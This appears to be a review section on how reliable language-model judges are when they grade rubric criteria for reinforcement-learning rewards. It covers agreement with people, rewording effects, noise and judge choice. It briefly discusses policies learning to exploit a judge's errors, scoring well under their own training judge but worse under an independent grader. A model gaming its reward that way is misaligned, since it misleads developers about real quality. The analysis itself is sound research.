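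RubricEval reports a check of this labelling procedure, in which the four models were right 96.6% of the time when they agreed. On disputed criteria, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, and the full procedure raised this to 85.4%. About one in seven of the disputed labels may be wrong, so a perfect judge might score only about 85% on them. The best of the 18 judges could be nearly perfect, or it could make the same mistakes as the models that wrote the labels. The range of scores shows that judges differ greatly on hard criteria, but it is weak evidence about how closely they match people.

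In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six language models labelled whether the sources cited in research reports were relevant and supported the claims, and a person settled the 378 cases on which the models disagreed. All eight judges under test did worse at assessing relevance on these cases than on the whole benchmark, while three of them did better at assessing factual support. This method saves human time, but nobody reviews the cases on which all six models agree, so any mistake they all make is recorded as the correct answer.

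### Flattery, length and other matters of taste

The second EUDAIMONIA study found the largest consistent gap between judges and human raters on flattery. People agreed with each other about whether praise was excessive on 90% of the responses, while each of the three judges agreed with people at least 20 percentage points less often. Huang, Zhu and colleagues call flattery the hardest judgement in their rubric to automate. This weakness is troubling in a training judge because a policy can easily produce more praise.

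Language model judges may also be poor at recognizing when a response is too long. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations as too brief, too long or about right. It recognized 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. The second figure is two responses out of 14, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 40%. The result also doesn't measure disagreement with people, because a language model wrote the conversations and the labels were assigned as part of that synthetic process.

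The same test shows that a judge can be too lenient despite fairly high agreement with the labels. On factual accuracy, the judge matched 87% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.64. It wrongly failed only 2 of the 72 accurate responses but passed 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones. Used as a training reward, it would often have rewarded false statements.

Mukherjee and colleagues compare checkable and subjective judgements more directly, because the same five judges and the same human raters scored the same answers on both. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 1 means perfect agreement in how they rank and space the answers, and 0 means no agreement.

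| What the raters scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contained hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On task requirements, which raters could check, the judges agreed with human raters 88% as much as the raters agreed with each other. The figure was 58% for language and 66% for hallucinations. When compared against the same reference scores as a held-out human rater, the best of the five judges did slightly better than that rater on task requirements, but no judge did better on language or hallucinations.

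The researchers count hallucination as subjective, which seems odd because a claim is either true or false. The low agreement between people suggests that they had trouble deciding what counts as hallucination. The languages may also make judging harder here than in most rubric training, and some of the judges, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, are old. The size of the gap may therefore be different for current judges working in English, but its pattern fits the results on flattery.

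### Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong

Language model judges can agree with each other more than they agree with people, although developers often treat agreement among several judges as a sign that the verdict is correct. In the table above, two judges agreed about as well as two people did on language and hallucinations, so a developer who looked only at the judges would have seen nothing wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues asked judges and people to choose the better of two answers to a separate set of health questions. The average kappa was 0.445 between two judges and 0.128 between a judge and the people.

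On flattery, too, the judges agreed more with each other than with people. Every pair of judges had a kappa of at least 0.68 across the full EUDAIMONIA benchmark. In the smaller sample that people graded, the judges' kappas with people were between 0.33 and 0.44, compared with 0.76 between two people.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data and similar training methods lead models to make the same mistakes, though they measured only the scores, not the cause. Gupta and Joshi cite another study's estimate that nine frontier judges amount to only about two independent votes. In the expert comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, the unanimous verdict of three frontier judges had a macro-F1 of 80.5 on the medical responses, no better than the 80.9 of Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

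A jury of language models can be less accurate than a single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took the median verdict of three language models on several sets of human-graded work. On every set, the median was less accurate than the best single judge in the comparison, and the difference reached 14.7 points on ELLIPSE, a collection of student essays. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that rewriting a rubric increased agreement among judges without bringing them closer to human raters.

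Mukherjee and colleagues trained the judges on human ratings. On the health questions, the judges then used a wider range of scores, much as people did, but their average correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.081 to about 0.13. The gain on RiceChem was much larger, perhaps because the chemistry criteria gave the human graders a more consistent standard, which the judges could then learn from their ratings.

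### Does the agreement hold during training?

A judge that agrees with human raters on ordinary responses might still be unreliable on the responses a policy learns to write, because training reinforces the judge's mistakes.

Low pass rates make this worse. Suppose only 10% of rollouts tell the worried daughter to take her father to hospital. The judge passes 95% of those and wrongly passes 10% of the others. It agrees with a physician on 90.5% of its verdicts, and its kappa is a fairly good 0.62, but nearly half of the rollouts it passes don't contain the advice. A small rate of false passes therefore does the most damage on criteria the policy has yet to learn, which is also where the reward most needs to be right.

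The study by Xie and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of whether agreement falls during training, since it used rollouts from steps 20 to 200. But it reports only one agreement figure for all those steps combined. Even with separate figures, a fall of a few points would have been hard to detect from ten solutions, or about 66 rubric items, per stage.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's agreement with medical experts on ordinary responses was only about four points below GPT-OSS-120B's, but the two models differed much more as training judges. Under GPT-4o-mini, a growing share of the newly credited criteria were ones that all three frontier judges rejected. Training under GPT-OSS-120B showed no such trend. The frontier judges are also models, and they had been compared with experts only on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They could share some of the training judge's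 errors, in which case the problem would be larger than measured.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study from outside reinforcement learning that supports the same conclusion. A judge without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, presumably because a capable model's wrong answers are more convincing. Gupta and Joshi stress that nobody has directly measured how much fixed tests understate the judge errors that a model can exploit during training.

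As a remedy, they recommend measuring how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails the policy's own responses, both at the start and at the end of training. For rubric rewards, this would mean asking people to grade fresh rollouts, with extra attention to criteria that the policy has only recently begun to satisfy. A few hundred such verdicts would be more informative about the reward than thousands on responses from an older model.

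## How much do scores change when the rubric is reworded?

Two developers who want the same thing from a reply will probably word their rubrics differently. One might write "Tells her to take him for emergency assessment now" and the other "Advises an immediate visit to an emergency department". If the judge's verdicts depend on the wording, the two developers are training on different rewards without knowing it. The wording doesn't make the reward fluctuate during a training run, because a run normally uses the same wording throughout.

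In a test of 25 judges, rewording a yes-or-no question changed about 6% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal inconsistency, and rewording a request for a rating changed about 18%. A small judge also did badly when a change in a criterion's meaning should have changed its verdicts. There is much less evidence on how stronger judges handle such changes.

### Two requirements and a baseline

A judge's verdict should stay the same when a criterion is only reworded, but respond to changes in its meaning. A judge can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. A judge that passes everything is unaffected by rewording, but it will also pass a reply on two contradictory criteria. A judge that answers at random will reverse many verdicts when a criterion's meaning is reversed, so it will appear to respond to meaning.

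A small change in wording can also change what a criterion requires. "Advises prompt medical assessment" looks like a paraphrase of the first developer's criterion, but a reply that recommends an appointment tomorrow might satisfy only the reworded version.

Both tests need a baseline because a judge's verdicts can change even when the rubric doesn't. Han and Kim had five judges grade the same HealthBench responses three times with identical prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed a verdict, while GPT-6 Luna's verdicts differed in 8.6% of the comparisons between runs. When the judges rated news summaries, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5, Luna's ratings differed in 24.6% of comparisons. If Luna changed 9% of its HealthBench verdicts after a rewording, run-to-run variation alone could explain the change.

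Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, subtract this noise:

cost of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

Suppose a judge passes a reply 90% of the time under one wording and 60% of the time under another. Its verdicts under the two wordings agree 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Two runs of the first wording agree 82% of the time and two runs of the second 52%, for an average of 67%. The cost is therefore −9 points, although the pass rate fell by 30. For a judge with no noise, a rewording that turned a certain pass into a certain fail would cost 100 points. In general, if pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings,

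cost = −½ × [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …]

Noise can hide the effect of wording because it pulls the two sets of probabilities toward the middle. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating 62.8% of the time across two wordings and 63.0% of the time when given the same wording twice. The difference of 0.2 percentage points doesn't show that the judge was stable, because it failed to reproduce more than a third of its ratings even when the wording stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore set aside any result where a judge repeated its ratings less than 90% of the time on the same wording.

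### Same meaning, different words

JudgeSense has 880 items labelled by people. Each of the 25 judges judged each item twice under each of two wordings of an instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The table shows the average effect of rewording.

| Task | Possible answers | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
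| The same ratings, grouped into high and low | 2 | −7.4 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | −5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 |

The researchers treated any loss below two points as too small to matter. After the analysis accounted for the tendency of models from the same developer to behave alike, only coherence and factuality clearly exceeded that limit. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, which has more neighbouring scores that a rewording can shift a verdict to. This supports using yes-or-no criteria over the 1-to-10 grade in implicit aggregation.

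A drop of 5.7 points per criterion is still considerable for a long rubric. If each of the 11 criteria in a typical HealthBench rubric were as sensitive to rewording as a factuality question, and the changes were independent, nearly half of all rollouts would have at least one verdict that depended on the wording.

That estimate is rough because JudgeSense reworded general instructions, which are simpler than rubric criteria. Bellibatlu and colleagues also did not have anyone independently confirm that the paired instructions call for the same judgement. They had reason to check, since they had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found several faults. In one of that version's factuality prompts, yes and no had swapped meanings, so judges that answered correctly seemed inconsistent.

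Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did ask people whether their prompts were equivalent. Working at the freelancing company Upwork, they took published judge prompts and had Claude 3 Opus reword each one four times. Annotators rated how far each pair of prompts required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for some differences in meaning. Five judge models then graded material from 12 datasets under all five wordings, at a temperature close to zero. (Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks words.)

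The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts.

| Who graded, and how | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Judges, five runs of the same prompt | 0.89 |
| People, different wordings | 0.80 |
| Judges, five wordings: is the answer supported by the evidence? | 0.69 |
| Judges, five wordings: is the answer correct? | 0.47 |
| Judges, five wordings: four qualities of dialogue | 0.26 to 0.39 |
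| Judges, five wordings: overall quality from 1 to 10 | 0.28 |

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the detailed results average 0.40 but the headline figure is 0.24. By either figure, rewording affected these judges more than it affected people. Most of the judges are old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A smaller comparison included GPT-5.1, but it measured how closely that model's scores matched GPT-4o's, not how much GPT-5.1's own scores change when the rubric is reworded.

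Random sampling can reduce agreement as much as rewording the rubric does. When Subasic and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7 without changing the prompt, kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A developer who wants consistent verdicts should therefore check the temperature before rewriting the rubric.

Rewording mostly changed which items the judges got wrong and had little effect on how well they did overall. On the three datasets with public human scores, the judges' correlation with people differed by at most 0.02 between the original prompt and the best alternative. The original prompt ranked third or fourth of the five, but the differences were too small to tell which wording was best. A developer who checks only a judge's average agreement with people could easily miss that a different wording would change many individual verdicts.

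Changes in ranking matter most for training, because GRPO depends on how rollouts compare. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under each wording. Between wordings, 43.3% of the models' positions changed on one test of factual answers, but none changed on one set of everyday dialogues. The models may have been closer in quality on the factual test, so a few changed scores were enough to reorder them. Rollouts from one policy are often close in quality too, so rewording the rubric could also reorder them.

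Averaging the scores from all five wordings raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42–0.49 to 0.54–0.55, but it requires five times as many judge calls. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare this with averaging five runs of a single prompt, so some of the gain may come from repeated grading rather than from the different wordings.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a rubric's wording than JudgeSense or the Prompt Lottery study. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini an original rubric, the same rubric with its criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase, and measured how well its scores matched human scores on essays, summaries and short descriptions of data. This agreement tended to shift more with methods in which the judge read the rubric directly than with the researchers' own method, RULERS.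 The gap was smaller for the data descriptions, which had a short and simple rubric.

RULERS has a language model turn the rubric into a detailed checklist once, and then applies that checklist unchanged to every response. The judge has to cite evidence from the text for its decisions, and a final step adjusts the scores to match the human scale, using 200 human-graded examples. When Hong and colleagues had the judge interpret the raw rubric afresh for each response, agreement with people fell on all four datasets:

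| Dataset | Fixed checklist | Rubric interpreted each time |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.708 | 0.677 |
| Summaries | 0.398 | 0.341 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.614 | 0.548 |

The scores are a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. The drops are all in the same direction, but each is less than twice its margin of error, so none is convincing on its own. The final adjustment may also account for some of the method's stability, because another method that processes its scores after judging was fairly stable too. A fixed checklist also keeps the reading of the rubric consistent, even if that reading is wrong.

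### Opposite meaning

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge reverses its verdict when the meaning of a criterion is reversed. The test used 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with replies from two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral-7B rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged the same reply against both versions. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's replies and 32.2% for Llama's.

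In most of the remaining cases, the judge decided that the reply satisfied neither version. That happened in 82.4% of cases for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama. This verdict is sometimes correct. A reply that never mentions hospital satisfies neither "advises going to hospital" nor "advises against going to hospital". Only a strict negation, such as "does not advise going to hospital", must get the opposite verdict from the original. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the rewritten criteria reversed the original meaning, but both kinds of opposite could pass that check. If Mistral often wrote criteria like "advises against going to hospital", the test overcounts the judge's failures.

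The results still give no evidence that the judge followed the change in meaning. At the published pass rates for each version, it would have reversed about 17.0% of its verdicts for Gemma and 32.7% for Llama if its verdicts on the two versions had been unrelated. The researchers observed almost exactly these rates.

A second experiment kept the criterion fixed and varied the reply. Mistral wrote one reply intended to satisfy the criterion and another intended to violate it, which largely avoids the problem with opposites.

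| Verdicts on the 493 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Passed only the reply meant to satisfy the criterion | 37.7% |
| Passed only the reply meant to violate it | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 22.7% |

The judge was therefore right about roughly 60% of the individual replies, when guessing would get 50%. Mistral may have caused some of the errors, since a 7-billion-parameter model won't always satisfy a medical criterion. Bagaria and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0 for all their models and report no repeated runs, so some of the errors may also be random. Such a weak result on obvious contrasts is a good reason not to use this judge for training, but it is poor evidence about larger judges.

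Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the replies. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable this way, because the text of a criterion is a good indication of how hard it is to satisfy. Most replies satisfy "uses clear language", for example, but few state an exact dose. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge hardly reads the reply. The researchers ran the reversal experiments to test whether differences in difficulty explained the accuracy.

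### Do stronger judges notice?

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a tool at the research institute RAND for testing judges in this way and applied it to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The tool changes the response, not the rubric, so it is comparable to the second experiment by Bagaria and colleagues but not to the test with reversed criteria.

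On two sets of safety tests, a language model rewrote responses so that the correct verdict was reversed. The four judges gave the new correct verdict 50% of the time on average on one set and 63% on the other. Each set had only ten original responses. The tool measures how often a judge matches the expected label, so a judge that graded the original response wrongly can fail a test even if it is perfectly consistent. On the second set, the judges averaged only 68% on repeated copies of unchanged responses, so most of the errors there may have little to do with the reversal.

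The judges did much better on records of agents at work. After an edit that introduced a violation, three of the four judges gave the expected verdict on 14 of 16 records, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, did so on 11. People had corrected 14 of these 16 edits before the judges saw them but had accepted the rewritten safety responses unchanged, so better test material may explain part of the difference. The harness shows that stronger judges can catch violations in long records, but it has too few examples to establish how often they miss a reversal.

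Newer judges can return a verdict that contradicts their own reasoning. In an example from Han and Kim, a HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a test response made up entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly explained that the response should fail, but then returned "true". Dev and colleagues dropped Sonnet 4.5 from their test of agents because its written reasoning often conflicted with the score it returned.

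Naming the fault directly and giving it a negative weight reduces this risk, because the judge then only reports whether the fault is present. The single case from Han and Kim isn't enough to tell how common such inversions are.

### Does clearer wording help?

If several judges disagree about a rubric clause, the clause may be ambiguous. Han and Kim tested whether rewriting such clauses helps, using five judges, three sets of human-graded responses and 129,770 judge requests. The judges first graded a sample of responses on each clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement, after seeing the disputed responses and the judges' reasons. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

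On SummEval, the set of news summaries, the new wording made the judges agree more. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.577 by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting the other clauses barely raised agreement, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed ones.

Agreement with experts did not detectably change. Han and Kim measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank the same items and runs from −1 to 1. The difference in tau was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so agreement could still have risen slightly or fallen somewhat more.

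The likely reason is that the rewriting used no human labels. The clause "Explains the danger of the fall" could require a reply to name the bleeding risk or to make the urgency clear. The editor can choose the first reading, and all five judges will then follow it even if the physicians meant the second. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

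The rewriting didn't clearly help on the other two datasets either. On HealthBench, the judges agreed with each other about as much as before. Their agreement with physicians fell by 0.023 in macro-F1, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But HealthBench was a weak test of the method, because only 5 of the 34 criteria changed and those 5 applied to 15% of the test cases.

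Han and Kim also had Opus rewrite each rubric once without information about disagreements. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset, which fits Subasic and colleagues' finding that average accuracy hardly depends on wording. But HealthBench's own grading prompt scored 0.062 lower than the simpler prompt used in the main comparison. HealthBench's prompt requires the judge to explain its decision before giving the verdict, and mistakes like Haiku's could account for part of the gap. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that how a developer asks for the verdict can matter more than how the criteria are worded.

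Adding information to a rubric may improve a judge's agreement with people more than rephrasing it does. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* by Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied essay scoring and instruction following. According to Han and Kim's description of the study, agreement tended to rise when rubrics included representative examples or more context, or when the judge graded each criterion in a separate call. It tended to fall when rubrics were more complex. Examples can show the judge where people draw the line between a pass and a fail, which rephrasing may leave unclear.

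### What rewording could do in training

These experiments test scoring but don't train a policy. A changed verdict affects training only if it changes how the rollouts in a group compare. If every rollout fails a stricter wording, judging that criterion wastes compute but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction. The same is true when a verdict depends only on the criterion's text, since every rollout gets the same verdict.

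Rubric wording does more harm when it changes the judge's verdict on only some rollouts. In the example of the man who hit his head, "prompt assessment" could lead the judge to accept advice to watch and wait, which is the error that reversed two of the four updates. The wording "emergency assessment now" might prevent that error.

The damage also depends on how often the phrase appears. When each prompt has its own rubric, thousands of criteria are worded differently, and the resulting errors may partly cancel. In a fixed rubric, one badly chosen phrase affects every prompt in the same way. Rubrics written by a single model may be somewhere in between, since the model is likely to reuse the same phrases.

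Some indirect evidence suggests that training is less sensitive to rewording than individual verdicts are. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on rubrics from six different models, the HealthBench scores were only about three points apart, although the rubrics differed in content as well as wording. Similar overall scores could still hide larger differences on particular criteria, such as whether the policy tells people to go to hospital. A direct test would compare policies trained on two wordings of the same rubric, criterion by criterion, with several training runs per wording to separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs.

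## How much depends on which model is the judge?

Switching to another judge can change the reward even if the rubric's wording stays the same. Whether the switch matters depends on which kind of stability the developer needs: one judge repeating its verdict when it grades the same output again, two judges agreeing about that output, or policies trained under different judges turning out equally good. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

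A strong judge repeats about 95% of its verdicts, and five different judges ranked 53 test entries, mostly AI models run with more or less thinking time, in almost the same order. Training results vary more. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model five times with the same rubrics but a different judge each time, and the resulting HealthBench scores were up to 4.3 points apart. That gap is larger than the improvement the weakest of the five trained models made. Each score came from a single training run, so part of the gap may be luck.

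### The same judge, asked twice

Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade a sample of responses three times, one criterion at a time. Pairs of verdicts on the same criterion agreed 94.6% of the time on medical prompts, and 95.0% and 95.2% of the time on two sets of science prompts. Cohen's kappa was between 0.86 and 0.88.

Agreement fell to 90.5% on the medical prompts and 86.0% on one of the science sets when the researchers counted only uncertain criteria, which they defined as those that between 10% and 90% of a policy's rollouts satisfy. GRPO learns mostly from these criteria, and the judge is least consistent on them.

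The researchers also recomputed the weighted-sum reward from the repeated verdicts and checked whether pairs of rollouts kept their order. On average, only 54.1% of pairs had different rewards and kept their order. About a quarter were tied, and 70.6% of the rest kept their order. The medical prompts did much better than the average, at 75.6%.

Even 95% agreement on verdicts allows this much reshuffling because comparing two rollouts on ten criteria takes 20 verdicts. If each verdict independently has a 95% chance of repeating, all 20 repeat only 36% of the time. Many of the changes are too small to matter, but two rollouts from the same policy often differ on just one or two criteria, so a small change can alter their order. Rubric Response Theory, the exam-style reward described earlier, raised the share of stable pairs to 59.5%, but with parameters fitted separately to each rubric, unlike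 in the researchers' training runs.

Overall preferences seem to be less repeatable than verdicts on single criteria. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, without a rubric. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, and on average 13.6% of its choices went against its own majority. The problem was concentrated in certain questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, but on another eight more than a fifth of its choices went against the majority. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. (Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.)

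The same judges also rated each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated ratings of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.2 to 0.4 points. This noise is a concern for implicit aggregation, which uses one such rating as the whole reward. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which makes the noise matter more, but rollouts from one policy are often just as similar.

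Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements makes verdicts more consistent, but the improvement is slow. A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, a majority of three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 trials. Few developers could afford 11 judge calls for every verdict in a training run.

### Different judges, the same outputs

The most thorough comparison of judges comes from *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 problems written by experts for Meta, about two thirds of them with rubrics. Five judges graded the answers from 53 test configurations, nearly all of which paired an AI model with a set amount of thinking time. The judges were Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4 Mini, the open model Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Gemini Flash (3 and 3.5).

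On individual criteria, the average kappa between two judges was 0.816. When the researchers ranked the configurations separately for each judge, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.996. The judges' rankings were therefore very similar, and no configuration's rank differed by more than five places between judges.

These figures are probably higher than most judges used in training would reach. The judges here saw the correct answer alongside each response, while a judge used in training often has only the rubric. The researchers had also rewritten criteria that judges repeatedly graded with low confidence.

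Agreement was highest on quantitative reasoning, with a kappa of 0.868, and lowest on a category called Constraints, at 0.682. Patel and colleagues describe the Constraints problems as subjective, but some of the disagreement may come from counting errors. One of their examples asks for five explanations of exactly 100 words each. A program can check this, but language models often miscount words. Judges also agreed relatively little on problems about language and intent, where differences in taste are a more likely cause.

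Much of the difference between judges came from some being consistently more lenient than others. Their average scores were up to 8.2 percentage points apart, so a model could appear to improve just because a more lenient judge had graded it. After the researchers estimated an offset for each judge and subtracted it, each of the five judges ranked configurations within three places of their positions on the combined leaderboard.

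### Why steady rankings don't guarantee steady rewards

A leaderboard score averages thousands of verdicts, while the reward for a single rollout averages only a few. Suppose a benchmark has 820 problems with six equally weighted criteria each. Changing one verdict from fail to pass raises the model's score by 0.02 percentage points. In training, the same change raises the rollout's reward by 17 points, because it is one of only six verdicts. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of verdicts but may not over six.

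The things being ranked also differ. Patel and colleagues ranked models as far apart as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 Pro, whereas GRPO ranks several attempts by one policy at one prompt. Even leaderboards become unreliable when the models are close. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 644 tasks, most of which required an agent to satisfy every item in a rubric to pass. The top four models scored within about two percentage points of each other. Scores from repeated runs of two other models had standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.7 points, so a second run could easily put the leaders in a different order. The paper reports that the rubric judge was stable in a separate check, so much of this variation probably came from the agents themselves.

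If one judge is more lenient than another and raises every rollout's reward by the same amount, GRPO removes that difference, though it would matter on a leaderboard. Judges can still disagree about which rollout is better, and a correlation of 0.996 between rankings of whole models gives little information about that. This disagreement does the most harm on prompts where a model's repeated attempts vary most, because GRPO has the most to learn from them. One result from GIM suggests that disagreement is also largest there. The judges' scores tended to differ more on problems where repeated attempts by the same model varied more (a rank correlation of 0.405).

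### Training under five judges

Liu and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, directly tested how the choice of judge affects training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the medical and science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Each judge read the whole rubric and returned one rating, as in implicit aggregation, but the criteria were not labeled by importance. Training lasted only 100 steps, each with eight prompts and eight rollouts per prompt.

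For medicine, the researchers tested the policies on the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, so they had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different developer, regrade most of the policies' responses. For science, they used GPQA-Diamond and averaged results over ten orderings of the answer options.

| Training judge | HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | GPQA-Diamond |
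|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 | – | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 | 0.290 | 37.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 38.4% |

All five policies improved on HealthBench, by about four to eight points depending on the judge used in training. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek as judges appear to tie for first. But when GLM, the independent grader, scored them, the GPT-4o-mini policy dropped 3.1 points and the DeepSeek policy only 0.7. The policy trained with the larger GPT-4o dropped 5.1. Policies trained with OpenAI's models apparently learned something that GPT-4o-mini rewards and GLM doesn't, so a developer who tests each policy with its own training judge may choose the wrong judge.

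No judge produced the best policy on every theme. Among the policies trained under DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek's scored highest on four of HealthBench's seven themes, including emergency referrals and asking for missing context. GPT-4o-mini's scored highest on the other three, including expressing uncertainty. But changing the judge did not fix the problem seen in the question about the father who hit his head. On similar conversations, those that clearly involved an emergency, every policy trained under a single judge scored 1 to 6 points lower than the untrained model, though there were only 132 such conversations, so the smaller drops could be chance.

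The science results are less clear. The researchers trained five policies per judge and tested them on half of GPQA-Diamond, where each judge's policies averaged between 0.345 and 0.406. The policies trained under DeepSeek, one of the best judges for medicine, had the lowest average. When the researchers tested one policy per judge on all 198 questions, with the answer options in ten different orders, the range shrank to 2.3 percentage points, and the policy trained under Gemini scored slightly below the untrained model. Much of the original spread may have come from using a small test and a single order of the options.

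*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trained policies under two judges. On science rubrics, the policy scored 0.643 when the judge was built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.594 when it was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. But the smaller judge was a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of having it write out a verdict. Because the judges differed in both method and size, the gap in scores can't be attributed to either alone.

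### Combining two judges

Liu and colleagues tested whether two judges, which might have different strengths, would produce a better reward than one. Their first method, a plain average of the ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek, produced a worse reward than DeepSeek alone. The policy trained on the average scored 0.307 on HealthBench, compared with 0.338 for DeepSeek alone and 0.296 for Gemini alone.

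Their own method, RaRE, makes two changes. The first gives more weight to the judge that is more certain. Each judge must answer with a single digit from 1 to 5, and the method reads the probability that the judge assigns to each digit. From these it calculates, for each judge,

E = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)

c = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

E is the expected rating and c is the judge's confidence, which is 1 if all the probability is on one digit. With judges A and B, the reward is

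r = [c(A) × E(A) + c(B) × E(B)] / (5 × [c(A) + c(B)])

Suppose one judge gives a reply to the worried daughter a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. Its expected rating is 4.1 and its confidence is 0.92. The other judge gives 2 and 4 a 50% chance each, so its expected rating is 3 and its confidence is 0.5. The weighted average is 3.71, which is somewhat closer to the more confident judge's rating than the plain average of 3.55 is, and the reward is 0.74.

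The second change drops rollouts on which the judges strongly disagree. For medicine, the limit on the gap between the judges' scores is 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points, so the reply above stays in with a gap of 1.1. If the gap exceeds the limit, the method replaces the rollout's reward with the average reward of the remaining rollouts in its group. This makes the rollout's advantage zero, so the policy moves neither toward nor away from it.

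| Judges | Method | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weights | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.295 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weights, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.364 | 0.355 |

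The best ensemble includes GPT-4o-mini, the model that graded the test. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the ensemble's lead, since it beat the best single judge by 2.5 points under GPT-4o-mini's grading and by 2.3 points under GLM's. The other ensemble that dropped disputed rollouts was less robust to the change of grader, scoring a point below DeepSeek alone under GLM.

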